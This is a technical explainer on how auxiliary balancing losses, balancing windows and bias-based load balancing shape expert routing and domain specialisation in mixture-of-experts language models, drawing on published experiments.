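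With only two experts, the gradient on expert 1's raw score simplifies to 2α/T times s_1 s_2 (f_1 − f_2). The product s_1 s_2 is largest at the boundary, where both gate scores are 0.5, and about 25 times smaller when they are 0.99 and 0.01. So the loss pushes hardest on tokens at the boundary and, taken alone, would move them across it. Tokens will collect there only if something opposes that push. The next-token objective may oppose it if it favours the original expert, and the loss itself reverses direction once enough tokens have crossed to make expert 2 the busier one. It is plausible that tokens collect at the boundary when the two objectives favour different experts, but the gradient doesn't imply that other tokens will.

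Anyone with the gate scores can measure how much this matters for a particular pattern by recording the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th highest scores. If a supposed group of tokens reaches its expert only by tiny margins, the grouping is poor evidence of a routing preference.

### How much the strength matters

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of OLMoE without the balancing loss. In its first layer, one expert initially received all the tokens. A second expert later received some, but the others remained almost unused. After only a few billion tokens, the model's prediction loss was higher on both training and validation data than that of the version trained with the balancing loss.

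Hou and Yurtsever got a milder result from smaller models built on the same design. They trained on one mix of text for 16,500 steps, then on code for another 16,500. Without balancing, and with 64 experts of which each token used eight, the busiest expert in a layer processed almost 90% of tokens on average, while about 45% of the experts received less than a quarter of an equal share. Yet when the first mix consisted of books, perplexity on code ended at 3.30 without the loss and 3.29 with it. These runs covered only about 1.1 billion tokens, so a gap like OLMoE's may not have had time to open, and each unbalanced figure comes from a single run. More of the experts also stayed in use than in OLMoE, so the degree of collapse without the loss evidently depends on the setting.

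They also varied α in the version that began with books. At α = 0.0001 the loss had little effect, and 43% of the experts still received less than a quarter of an equal share. The proportion fell to 24% at 0.001 and to 0.2% at 0.01, the value that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Perplexity was lowest at 0.0001 and rose slightly as α increased.

A published coefficient is hard to interpret without its formula. Muennighoff and colleagues describe f_i as the fraction of tokens that an expert receives, while Hou and Yurtsever use the fraction of routing slots. With eight active experts per token, the token fractions add up to eight rather than one, so the same α gives a loss eight times as large. A coefficient of 0.01 with token fractions is therefore equivalent to 0.08 with slot fractions.

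Even a strong balancing loss leaves some imbalance. Hou and Yurtsever compare the loss to a proportional controller, a device that corrects an error with a force proportional to its size. If the next-token objective steadily pulls tokens towards a popular expert, the loss can counter that pull only while the expert is overloaded, because it exerts no force when the load is even. Routing settles where the two forces cancel, and the remaining imbalance is roughly proportional to 1/α. The analysis assumes that every raw score can move independently, but all tokens share the same router weights. With that caveat, the experts that remain busiest in a loss-balanced model show which way the next-token objective was pulling, although that pull may have begun with chance differences in the starting weights. How much busier they are depends on α.

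### Whether the loss prevents specialisation

The formula for the balancing loss doesn't imply that the loss in general keeps experts from specialising in domains. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it could, and that this may be why earlier researchers found so little specialisation. If a batch has equal amounts of Thai, Python, contracts and poetry, and a layer with four experts sends each to a different expert, every load is 0.25, the loss is α, and its gradient is zero for every token, however confident the router is. A router that assigned tokens at random would also have loads of about 0.25 and a loss of about α, so the loss doesn't favour either router.

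A balancing loss constrains the size of the group of tokens each expert receives. If 60% of the tokens are web prose and each token uses one of four experts, an even load requires at least three experts to handle prose, because no expert may take more than 25% of the tokens. If 5% of the tokens are Thai, an expert that takes all of them must fill the other four fifths of its load with other text. The number of experts that serve a domain therefore partly reflects the domain's share of the training data, and an expert may handle a puzzling mixture of subjects because no single subject filled its load.

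The loss also discourages generalists among the routed experts. An expert that processed every token would have N/K times an equal share, which is eight times in OLMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues see merit in experts that are active for most or all tokens and would prefer the model to learn them, but they note that the loss penalises this. So when a model trained with the loss has no such routed expert, we can infer little about whether one would have suited its data.

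OLMoE-1B-7B is evidence against the strong form of the claim, since it was trained with the loss and its developers report that its experts specialise by domain and vocabulary. An even load also needn't reduce domain specialisation much. When Hou and Yurtsever used a bias to bring the same model close to perfect balance on a mixed corpus, its choice of experts depended on the domain about as much as it did without balancing.

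The cost is much higher when the training data are narrow. Hou and Yurtsever took the released OLMoE-1B-7B and continued its training on code alone, with different values of α:

| α | MaxVio on code | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on the earlier data | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 7.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 0.46 |
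| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 8.38 | 0.41 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before this extra training, the model's perplexity on the earlier data was 5.46, so most of the forgetting came from training on code, though a strong balancing loss made it considerably worse. Balancing the load when all the data is code sends code to all 64 experts, including those that had mostly handled other material. Hou and Yurtsever believe that the reassigned tokens overwrote what those experts had learned, though they didn't trace the damage to particular experts.

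Some of the damage probably comes from the balancing loss's gradient rather than from even routing. The gradient competes with the next-token objective over the same weights, and at a high α this can itself harm predictions. When Hou and Yurtsever balanced the model with a bias instead, they reached a MaxVio of 0.90 with a perplexity of 7.39 on the earlier data. With the loss, they needed an α of 0.4 to reach a similar MaxVio of 0.95, and perplexity was 7.60. Compared with the perplexity of 7.21 at α = 0.01, the bias added 0.18 and the loss 0.39, so about half of the loss's increase at that level of balance seems to come from its gradient. Each figure comes from a single training run.

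## Over which tokens balance is counted

Whether a balancing loss penalises a router for separating domains depends on its balancing window.

Take a layer with two experts, of which each token uses one, and two sequences of equal length, one of code and one of prose. The router separates them perfectly. Every code token has gate scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and goes to expert 1, and every prose token has 0.1 and 0.9 and goes to expert 2. The table gives the balancing loss with its strength α left out:

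| Window | Loads | Average gate scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sequence alone | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8 |
| Prose sequence alone | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 2 × (0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 1.8 |
| Both sequences | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.0 |

A loss of 1.0 is the minimum whenever the loads match the average gate scores, so when balance is counted over both sequences, the gradient is zero. When it is counted over one sequence at a time, the loss lowers expert 1's raw score for every code token and raises expert 2's. This continues until each expert receives about half the code tokens or the gradient from the next-token objective cancels the gradient from the balancing loss.

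### How windows become small

Large training runs split each global batch across many devices. Each device processes a micro-batch of a few sequences, often several micro-batches in turn, before the optimiser updates the weights once for the global batch. Qiu and colleagues report that most open-source training frameworks, including Megatron-Core and DeepSpeed-MoE, calculated the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Falke and colleagues point out that a micro-batch may hold only one sequence when the model is large. A loss described as balancing "the batch" can therefore unintentionally be close to a per-sequence loss. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, define the load in OLMoE "for one batch", which could mean a micro-batch or the global batch.

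Widening the window requires little communication. Each device shares only its N load counts, then multiplies the combined loads by its own average gate scores. Averaging the results over devices gives exactly the loss for all the tokens together. *GRIN* (2024) described this method first, and Qiu and colleagues developed it independently. When devices work through several micro-batches per update, Qiu and colleagues also keep a running total of the load counts from earlier micro-batches to approximate the load over the global batch.

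In a record of the recipe, the number of sequences in the window is therefore more useful than the word "global", which is too imprecise. In *EMO* (2026), "global" covers all devices but not the micro-batches that each device processes in turn.

### What a narrow window adds

A short calculation shows what the narrow window penalises. Suppose there are M windows of equal size, and expert i has load f_i^j and average gate score P_i^j in window j. Then

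$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{j} P_i^{j} \;=\; N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\,\bar P_i \;+\; N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Cov}_j\big(f_i^{j}, P_i^{j}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over all windows. The left side is the narrow-window loss. The first term on the right is the wide-window loss, and the second measures how far each expert's load and gate scores rise and fall together from one window to the next. In the example, this second term is 0.8, the difference between 1.8 and 1.0. The narrow loss is the wide loss plus a penalty on specialising in anything that varies between windows.

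The penalty has little effect on specialisation in commas, but it discourages specialisation in Chinese characters, which fill some sequences and are absent from others. A narrow window can therefore suppress specialisation in particular tokens too, if those tokens are concentrated in certain documents.

The penalty shrinks quickly as windows grow. If each window contains n sequences drawn at random from equal amounts of code and prose, the example router's extra term averages 0.8/n, so the expected loss is 1.8 for one sequence, 1.4 for two, 1.1 for eight and 1.025 for 32. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes small-batch balancing as a biased version of the real goal, balance over the whole data distribution. Even a global batch is only a sample of that distribution, but with hundreds of varied sequences the bias is small.

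### The Qwen team's experiments

Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models of three sizes with narrow and wide windows. Each token used four routed experts, out of 64 in the smallest model and 160 in the other two, and all the models also had four shared experts. There was no capacity limit. Sequences were 4,096 tokens long, and the global batch held 512 of them in the runs on 120 billion tokens and 1,024 in the runs on 400 billion. The table gives the average perplexity on held-out text:

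| Parameters (total / active) | Training tokens | Narrow window | Perplexity | Wide window | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120B | 4 sequences | 8.167 | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 400B | 2 sequences | 7.383 | 512 sequences | 7.199 |
| 15B / 2.54B | 400B | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 512 sequences | 5.603 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 128 sequences plus running count | 5.779 |

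On the smallest model, they also tried windows of 2 to 512 sequences. Perplexity fell with each increase, but more slowly after 128. Widening the window from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than raising the number of active experts from four to six, which requires 50% more expert computation per token. A wider window also helped when they used a balancing bias. Perplexity was 8.521 when they updated the bias from 4 sequences and 8.080 when they used 512.

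To look for specialisation, they recorded how often each expert was among the four chosen for a token, using text from different domains. An even load would give every expert a frequency of about 0.06 or lower. In the model with micro-batch balancing, nearly all experts had the same frequency on English literature. A few were chosen somewhat more often on code and mathematics, but none exceeded 0.15. With the global window, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instruction data shared many of their busiest experts, and these hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code. General English instructions had fewer experts with unusually high frequencies, as expected of a mixed category.

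The four chosen experts also had higher combined gate scores with the global window. Qiu and colleagues read this as a sign that routing had become better aligned with the language-modelling task, because the balancing loss and the z-loss both favour uniform scores. Widening the window may also have raised the scores directly, whether or not the new routing was more useful, because a narrow window penalises confident scores on domain-specific text more heavily. The lower perplexity is better evidence that the new routing was more useful.

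Experiments by a separate team, Falke and colleagues, support the main result on different data. In their small models, they balanced load over windows of 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences. Wider windows let experts specialise in one language with less unevenness in how often each expert was used. The choice of balancing method made little difference by comparison. In their larger models, load over the global batch was equally even with windows of 4, 16 and 64 sequences, so evenness can't explain why the models with wider windows predicted text better. The gains were largest on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics, which fits the idea that they came from experts specialising by domain.

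### More tokens or more varied tokens

A wide window contains more varied text than a narrow one. It also contains more tokens, which makes the measured loads less noisy. To separate these two effects, Qiu and colleagues used a control they call shuffling. They pooled the expert choices from all devices and calculated the loads from a random sample of tokens the size of one micro-batch. This kept the variety of the wide window while using only as many tokens as the narrow one.

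| Loads calculated from | Perplexity, 120B tokens | Perplexity, 400B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Global batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random sample recovered 98% of the improvement in the shorter runs and 91% in the longer ones, so variety accounts for nearly all of it. This makes sense given the size of the samples. Four sequences contain 16,384 tokens, and with four of 64 experts active per token, an expert with an equal share gets 1,024 of them. Chance would change that count by only about 3%.

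This control is the best evidence that the narrow window harms the model because the text in it is too uniform. However, Qiu and colleagues report only perplexity and benchmark scores for it. One can reasonably infer that domain experts also return under shuffling, but the paper reports expert frequencies only for the ordinary micro-batch and global windows.

### Changing the window during training

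Designers can change the window partway through training, so a report that names the final window may not be enough. Qiu and colleagues tested this on the smallest model over 100,000 training steps:

| Window | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 sequences throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 sequences throughout | 7.199 |
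| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

The run that switched at step 10,000 had the wide window for 90% of its training but got only 54% of the benefit. Its balancing loss quickly fell to about the level of the run that used the wide window from the start, so the remaining gap isn't due to uneven load. Qiu and colleagues connect the gap to earlier findings, including some from OLMoE, that routing settles early in training. The experts may also contribute, because once each has learned from a mix of all domains, sending a whole domain to one of them does less to lower the next-token loss.

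In the last row of the table, switching to the narrow window after 50,000 steps with the wide one removed almost all of the benefit, so early choices aren't permanent. Tightening the constraint can evidently break up an established pattern, but relaxing it doesn't make up for what the model failed to learn early on. Only perplexity was measured in these runs, so it is unknown how far domain experts appeared or dissolved.

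The window used at the start of training therefore deserves the most attention when one interprets a routing pattern. If a developer widened it only later, the routing may still reflect the narrow one. Similarly, DeepSeek-V4's training sequences grew longer over time, so if its small per-sequence loss affected specialisation at all, the short early sequences probably mattered most.

### Weakening the narrow loss

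Qiu and colleagues found that weakening the narrow-window loss helped much less than widening the window. With windows of 4 sequences, reducing α from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and reducing it further to 0.001 gave 8.159. The wide window with α at 0.008 gave 8.038, so the best of the weaker settings closed only a tenth of the gap.

Falke and colleagues' results suggest why. With a window of one sequence, weakening the loss let experts specialise by language but left some with too few tokens, and the trade-off between specialisation and balance was almost linear. A weak loss over a narrow window penalises harmless imbalance, such as a Thai article using four Thai experts, and harmful imbalance, where the same experts are heavily used on all text, alike. A wide window distinguishes the two because the Thai experts' light use elsewhere offsets their heavy use on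 one article.

Some recipes combine a wide window with a small narrow-window loss to keep devices evenly busy. In Qiu and colleagues' largest model, the wide window slowed training by 5.8%, mostly because local loads were uneven. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight, starting at step 20,000, reduced the slowdown to 2.6%. Perplexity rose from 5.779 to 5.795. Qiu and colleagues call this a minimal decrease in performance, but it reversed about a fifth of the improvement from the wide window. A small narrow-window loss in a recipe is not proof that domain experts were suppressed, but it should still be taken into account.

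### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek found a smaller effect in the same direction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares a balancing loss per sequence, a balancing loss over the whole training batch, and a balancing bias that also uses loads from the whole batch:

| Balancing method | Validation loss, 1B model | Validation loss, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
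| Loss over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Bias, updated from the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The two batch-wide methods tie at both sizes. They balanced the batch about equally well, so the comparison is fairly clean. The tie suggests that the bias beat the per-sequence loss because it counts balance over more tokens.

The difference of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.5% in perplexity, compared with 1.6% and 2.6% for the equivalent differences in Qiu and colleagues' smallest model. DeepSeek's difference could be smaller because of its data, its packing of documents or the strength of its per-sequence loss. The published figures aren't enough to say which, and the size of the effect is less well established than its direction.

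DeepSeek also compared expert loads in two models with 16 billion parameters, using several domains from the Pile, a public collection of text. Experts specialised more clearly by domain in the model balanced with a bias than in the one balanced with losses. But the models differed in both balancing method and window, and the cleaner three-way comparison reports only validation loss. Attributing the difference in specialisation to the window alone would require load profiles from a model with the batch-wide loss.

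### How documents are packed

The effect of a window depends on what its sequences contain. Developers usually pack several short documents into each fixed-length training sequence. Qiu and colleagues say that developers commonly fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain, to control the data mixture more precisely. A micro-batch of four such sequences is hardly more varied than one sequence. This might be why widening the window from 2 to 4 sequences gave them only about a fifth of the total improvement from 2 to 512. With randomly mixed sequences, the same change would have halved the extra penalty.

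Packing documents from different domains into each sequence weakens the penalty even when balance is counted over one sequence at a time. Falke and colleagues estimate that a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five documents from Dolma 3, a public training corpus whose documents average 1,650 tokens. Under the simple calculation above, five independently chosen documents would reduce the extra penalty from 0.8 to 0.16. Counting balance over a global batch nearly removes it, because the batch contains hundreds or thousands of sequences. Packing also helps less with long documents, since a long program or a book can fill a whole sequence by itself.

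Balancing over a narrow window causes the most trouble when a model is supposed to route whole documents consistently, as the model in *EMO* was trained to do. The training constraint pushed it to use similar experts throughout a document, while the micro-batch balancing loss pushed it to use all experts within a few documents. Training became unstable, with spikes in the size of the gradient, and balancing across devices made it much steadier.

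### What the frequencies measure

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of specialisation relies mainly on how often each domain uses each expert. They did not remove the supposed mathematics experts to test whether performance fell more on mathematics than on other subjects. The frequencies show that the window changed which experts received which tokens, but not what the experts do with them.

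Frequencies also do not show which kind of specialisation the wide window restored. Chinese law and Chinese literature share thousands of characters that rarely occur in English text, so an expert for common Chinese characters would look like a Chinese domain expert. Similarly, an expert for brackets and indentation could look like a code expert. The narrow window penalises specialisation in any token that clusters in certain sequences, so removing the penalty could bring out experts for tokens, for subjects or for both. Comparing the routing of the same token in different domains, such as "return" in code and in a novel, would help to distinguish them.

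Equal expert frequencies can also hide a pattern in the routing. Suppose a layer has four experts and each token uses two. The router could send half of the code tokens to experts 1 and 2 and the other half to 3 and 4, while splitting prose between the pairs 1 and 3 and 2 and 4. Every expert then has an equal share in both domains, and even a per-sequence balancing loss is at its minimum, but the pair of experts a token uses always identifies it as code or prose. Whether trained routers do this is an empirical question that can't be settled from the frequencies of single experts.

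### Reading an absence of domain experts

If a model was balanced over small windows and shows no domain experts, their absence is almost no evidence about its training data, because the balancing would have produced much the same flat expert frequencies whether or not separate experts for code and prose would have been useful. The absence is also weak evidence about what the model represents. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in five released models that sequences from a web corpus and a mathematics corpus tended to have less similar hidden states than sequences from the same corpus. To find out whether a model distinguishes two domains, it is therefore better to compare its hidden states before drawing conclusions from the router.

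Weak specialisation can also have causes other than a narrow balancing window. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lack of domain experts in Mixtral to the narrow window, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think upcycling is the likely cause. In a deeper version of Falke and colleagues' model, the first mixture-of-experts layer specialised little by language at any window size, while the last specialised strongly. Weak specialisation in an early layer may therefore have little to do with balancing.

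If a model is known to have been balanced over a narrow window, finding clear domain experts is more informative than finding none, because they formed despite a penalty. The next-token objective probably favoured them strongly, unless packing had already mixed the domains within each window or the balancing loss was very weak. With a wide window, the absence of domain experts is some evidence about the data, but only for domains that the training mix contained in reasonable amounts. Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models and the model in the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) use global-batch balancing, so they are better places to look for domain experts than older models trained with a framework's defaults. When the window is unknown, it is safest to treat flat frequencies as inconclusive.

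## Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

A balancing bias evens out the load by changing which experts the layer selects, while only the next-token objective trains the router's weights. The experts that process a token can therefore differ from those with the highest gate scores, so a routing pattern may appear in the selections, in the gate scores, or in both.

### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues start every bias at zero and repeat these steps for each training batch:

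1. Add each expert's bias to its gate score for every token, and select the K experts with the highest sums.
2. Weight the outputs of the selected experts by their gate scores without the bias, and train on the batch as usual, treating the biases as constants.
3. Count the tokens that each expert received.
4. Raise the bias of every expert with fewer tokens than average by a fixed step, and lower the bias of every expert with more.

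If c_i is the number of tokens that expert i received, c̄ the average over experts and u the step, the update is

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

The table shows the selection for one token with K = 2 and a sigmoid gate:

| Expert | Gate score | Bias | Sum | Selected | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.57 | no | none |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | yes | 0.60 |
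| 3 | 0.55 | +0.08 | 0.63 | yes | 0.55 |

The layer selects experts 3 and 2 and leaves out expert 1, which has the highest gate score. Expert 3 has the highest sum, but its output gets a smaller weight than expert 2's.

Expert 3 also trains on this token, and expert 1 does not. If Ahrac and colleagues are right that a router row becomes a summary of the tokens its expert received, the gate scores themselves gradually come to reflect routing caused by the bias.

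Wang and colleagues update the biases only after each batch because using the current batch's loads would let later tokens influence the routing of earlier ones. They settled on a step of 0.001 because 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly early in training and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later. They also tried steps proportional to the load error, which balanced the load slightly better but did not lower perplexity. For softmax gates they used the proportional version because the gap between two experts' softmax scores also depends on all the other experts' scores.

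The bias can be large compared with the scores it adjusts. With 64 experts, softmax gate scores average 0.016. Hou and Yurtsever balanced a 64-expert model with a proportional update, and its root-mean-square bias was 0.04, which is large enough to change which experts are chosen even when their scores are not nearly tied.

### DeepSeek-V3's settings

DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid gate, rescales the selected gate scores to sum to one and updates its biases from the load over the whole training batch. The update step was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and zero for the last 500 billion, which fixed the biases for the rest of training. If a developer keeps updating the biases to the end, their final values depend slightly on the last few batches. A token whose top scores, with biases added, differ by a few thousandths might then have gone to another expert if training had stopped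 slightly earlier.

DeepSeek also kept a balancing loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within each sequence. This loss counts the experts that would be in the top K by gate score without the bias. It therefore pushes the gate scores themselves towards an even load in each sequence, and setting the bias to zero afterwards does not undo this.

At DeepSeek's weight the effect is probably small, but other developers use a larger weight. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a bias-balanced recipe that gives DeepSeek's sequence loss a weight of 0.001. The recipe also adds a router z-loss, which the paper describes as purely a numerical guard that doesn't interfere with the bias. With a sigmoid gate this is doubtful, because the z-loss tends to lower all raw scores. Raw scores of 1 and 0 become gate scores of 0.73 and 0.50, a gap of 0.23. If both raw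 scores fall by 4, the gate scores are 0.047 and 0.018, and a bias difference of 0.05 is enough to reverse their order. The recipe's z-loss weight is only 0.0001, so the effect may be minor.

An appendix to DeepSeek's model report gives the comparison of domain loads under the two methods that the section on balancing windows introduced. It covers three domains of the Pile: Wikipedia, GitHub and DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek divided each expert's load in each domain by an equal share, so values of 1 throughout would mean that the experts did not specialise between the three. The values varied more in the bias-balanced model, throughout its layers. These loads count the experts that actually ran, with the bias applied. The two models also differed in their windows, and the Qwen team found that the bias method needs a wide one. The appendix therefore shows that a bias-balanced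 model can have clear domain experts, but not that the bias produced them.

### The bias as a price

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) treats balancing as an assignment problem, in which K experts are chosen for each of T tokens to maximise the total gate score while each of the N experts receives exactly L = KT/N tokens. The biases are dual variables in this problem, and they make popular experts less likely to be chosen when negative and unpopular experts more likely to be chosen when positive.

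It takes one equation to see why this is useful. For any assignment with a perfectly even load,

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_t}\big(s_{i,t}+b_i\big)=\sum_{t}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_t}s_{i,t}+L\sum_{i}b_i$$

where 𝒯_t is the set of experts chosen for token t. The last term is the same for every even assignment. Top-K selection makes the left side as large as possible, so if the result is even, no other even assignment has a higher total gate score. Well-adjusted biases therefore balance the load with the smallest possible sacrifice of the router's preferences, as measured by gate scores.

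Han and Zhong also work out which tokens change experts after an update, assuming the gate scores stay fixed. A token can move from an overloaded expert to a balanced or underloaded one, or from a balanced expert to an underloaded one, but never the reverse. It moves only if the two experts' sums were less than 2u apart, which is 0.002 at the usual step, so each update moves only tokens near the cut-off. But the biases accumulate and can eventually override large differences in gate score. In the worked example, expert 3's bias is 0.13 higher than expert 1's, so the layer ranks expert 3 above expert 1 for any token whose gate score for expert 1 is higher by less than that.

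Sun (2025), in *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, solves nearly the same problem afresh for every batch and layer instead of taking one small step. The method sets each expert's adjustment to a quantile of the tokens' scores, chosen so that about the right number of tokens score above it. In a model with 64 experts, the highest MaxVio during training was 0.19 with the best setting, compared with 2.71 for Wang and colleagues' method, which starts with unadjusted biases. Kimi K3's Quantile Balancing sounds similar from its description. But Sun's method computes its adjustments from the scores of the same batch it routes, so it seems open to the leak from later tokens that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

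### The bias as accumulated error

Hou and Yurtsever describe the same update as integral control, in which a correction keeps growing for as long as an error persists. With a fixed step, the current bias is

$$b_i = u \times (\text{batches underloaded} - \text{batches overloaded})$$

A bias of 0.08 at a step of 0.001 means that the expert was underloaded in 80 more batches than it was overloaded. If an expert receives no tokens, its bias rises until it receives some. An integral controller can also remove the lasting imbalance that a balancing loss leaves. Wang and colleagues' version does this less reliably because it ignores the size of the error. A bias stops drifting once the expert is overloaded as often as it is underloaded, even if the overloads are larger.

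Hou and Yurtsever measured MaxVio over 2,000 steps combined and divided it by the average MaxVio of single steps. The ratio is 1 if the same expert is the busiest in every step. In a model trained with the balancing loss, it was above 0.65 in every layer. With either of two bias methods, it was below 0.25 in all but two layers. The busiest expert in one batch of a bias-balanced model is therefore often not the busiest in the next, so we can learn little from it about the router's preferences.

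The biases are more informative, since a strongly negative bias marks an expert that would otherwise attract too many tokens, whether because of the data or its starting weights.

### Prediction quality

Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient of a balancing loss interferes with language modelling and that a bias avoids the damage. Comparisons of the two methods have given mixed results, including one in Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*:

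| Experiment | Measure | Loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1B, sigmoid | perplexity | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B, sigmoid | perplexity | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1B, softmax | perplexity | 9.604 | 9.599 |
| Han and Zhong, 1B | validation loss | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Sun, 16 experts | perplexity | 12.46 | 11.13 |
| Sun, 64 experts | perplexity | 10.00 | 10.30 |
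| Teng and colleagues, 10.3B | average test score (higher is better) | 0.6625 | 0.6431 |

Differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Teng and colleagues used a bias update step of 0.01 in their larger model, ten times the usual value, and suggest that small batches may have made the bias less effective in their smaller one. Sun used a single strength for the loss and a single step for the bias. The balancing gradient does not appear to harm performance in every training recipe.

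None of these comparisons measured specialisation in the bias-balanced models. Xu and colleagues express the common view that bias balancing gives experts "maximum freedom to specialize". Hou and Yurtsever tested how much experts specialise under bias balancing and found that it depended heavily on the training data.

### A probe with and without the bias

Hou and Yurtsever trained the released OLMoE-1B-7B further without balancing, with a balancing loss, with Wang and colleagues' bias, and with their own bias method, which changes the bias in steps proportional to the error. They tested each method from a warm start and a cold start. In the warm start, they trained the model for 16,500 steps, about 540 million tokens, on a mixed corpus with six domains, including web text, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, and then for another 16,500 steps on code alone. In the cold start, they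 trained the released model on code straight away.

To measure specialisation, they ran each model on 256 held-out sequences of 4,096 tokens from each of seven domains (code and the six in the mixed corpus). They counted how often each expert served each domain and calculated the routing mutual information, which is how much knowing the chosen expert reduces uncertainty about the domain, in nats. The maximum for seven domains is 1.95, and shuffling the domain labels gave 0.0007. The table gives averages over the 16 layers. MaxVio covers the data each model had just trained on, which was the mixed corpus for the second column and code for the other two.

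| Model | After mixed corpus: MaxVio / information | After code, cold start: MaxVio / information | After code, warm start: MaxVio / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.91 / 0.146 | 5.79 / 0.137 | 5.71 / 0.143 |
| Loss, α = 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.135 | 4.29 / 0.110 | 4.42 / 0.114 |
| Bias, applied | 0.34 / 0.145 | 0.46 / 0.074 | 0.51 / 0.077 |
| Same model, bias removed | 0.87 / 0.147 | 4.14 / 0.110 | 4.61 / 0.125 |

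The released model scored 0.141 before further training. Hou and Yurtsever's bias method balanced the load better, with a MaxVio of 0.11 after training on code, but its mutual information was within 0.001 of that of Wang and colleagues' method.

On the mixed corpus, the bias evened out the load and barely reduced specialisation. A bias is the same for every token, so it mainly cancels an expert's average popularity over the training data, and the differences between domains remain. If the training data are all code, an expert's average popularity is its popularity with code, so the bias spreads code over all the experts. The same biases also apply when the model reads other text, and they make the other domains more similar in which experts they use. Hou and Yurtsever attribute about half of the lost information to code and half to the other domains.

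Removing the bias after the cold start raised the information from 0.074 to 0.110, closing 57% of the gap to the unbalanced model's 0.137. After the warm start, removing it closed 73% of the gap. The remaining difference comes from the model's weights, which evidently changed because of the bias even though they received no gradient from it.

### Comparing at equal balance

A fair comparison of the damage done by the bias and the loss needs models with about the same balance, which the cold-start results don't provide. Information was lower with the bias (0.074) than with the loss (0.110), but the loss had barely balanced the model. Its MaxVio on code was 4.29, compared with 0.46 for the bias.

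Hou and Yurtsever therefore also trained models with α at 0.08 and 0.4. Each increase evened the load further and reduced the mutual information. At 0.4, the mutual information was lower than in the bias-balanced model, even though the load on the probe text was still less even. On individual training batches of the cold start, the two models were similarly balanced, with an average MaxVio of 0.95 for the loss and 1.01 for the bias. The overload in bias-balanced models moves between experts, so it largely averages out over the much longer probe text. By either measure, the bias preserved more specialisation for the balance it achieved. Hou and Yurtsever show the mutual information for the two stronger losses only in a graph, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

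We can also compare the models at similarly poor balance, using the model trained with a loss at α = 0.01 and the bias-balanced model with its bias removed. After the cold start, both had an information of 0.110. After the warm start, the model trained with the bias had slightly more, 0.125 compared with 0.114. So training with the bias doesn't always leave the router weights more specialised than training with a weak loss.

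Hou and Yurtsever's intervals for the mutual information, all narrower than 0.006, cover the choice of probe text but not the randomness of training. The continued training was also tiny compared with OLMoE's original training with a balancing loss. The probe shows what happens when a developer changes the balancing method late in training. A model balanced with a bias from the start might give different results.

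### Predictions without the bias

Hou and Yurtsever also measured perplexity after setting the bias to zero in the models trained on code. The table shows Wang and colleagues' method, with the model trained without balancing for comparison:

| Start | Test text | Bias applied | Bias removed | No balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | code | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Cold | earlier mixed data | 7.36 | 7.17 | 7.23 |
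| Warm | code | 2.24 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Warm | earlier mixed data | 6.28 | 6.13 | 6.07 |

Removing the bias lowered perplexity in every case, even though the models had trained with it. The experts evidently worked better when the gate scores alone selected them, so those scores hold useful information that the bias overrides. Hou and Yurtsever do not recommend removing the bias at inference, because the load becomes very uneven again.

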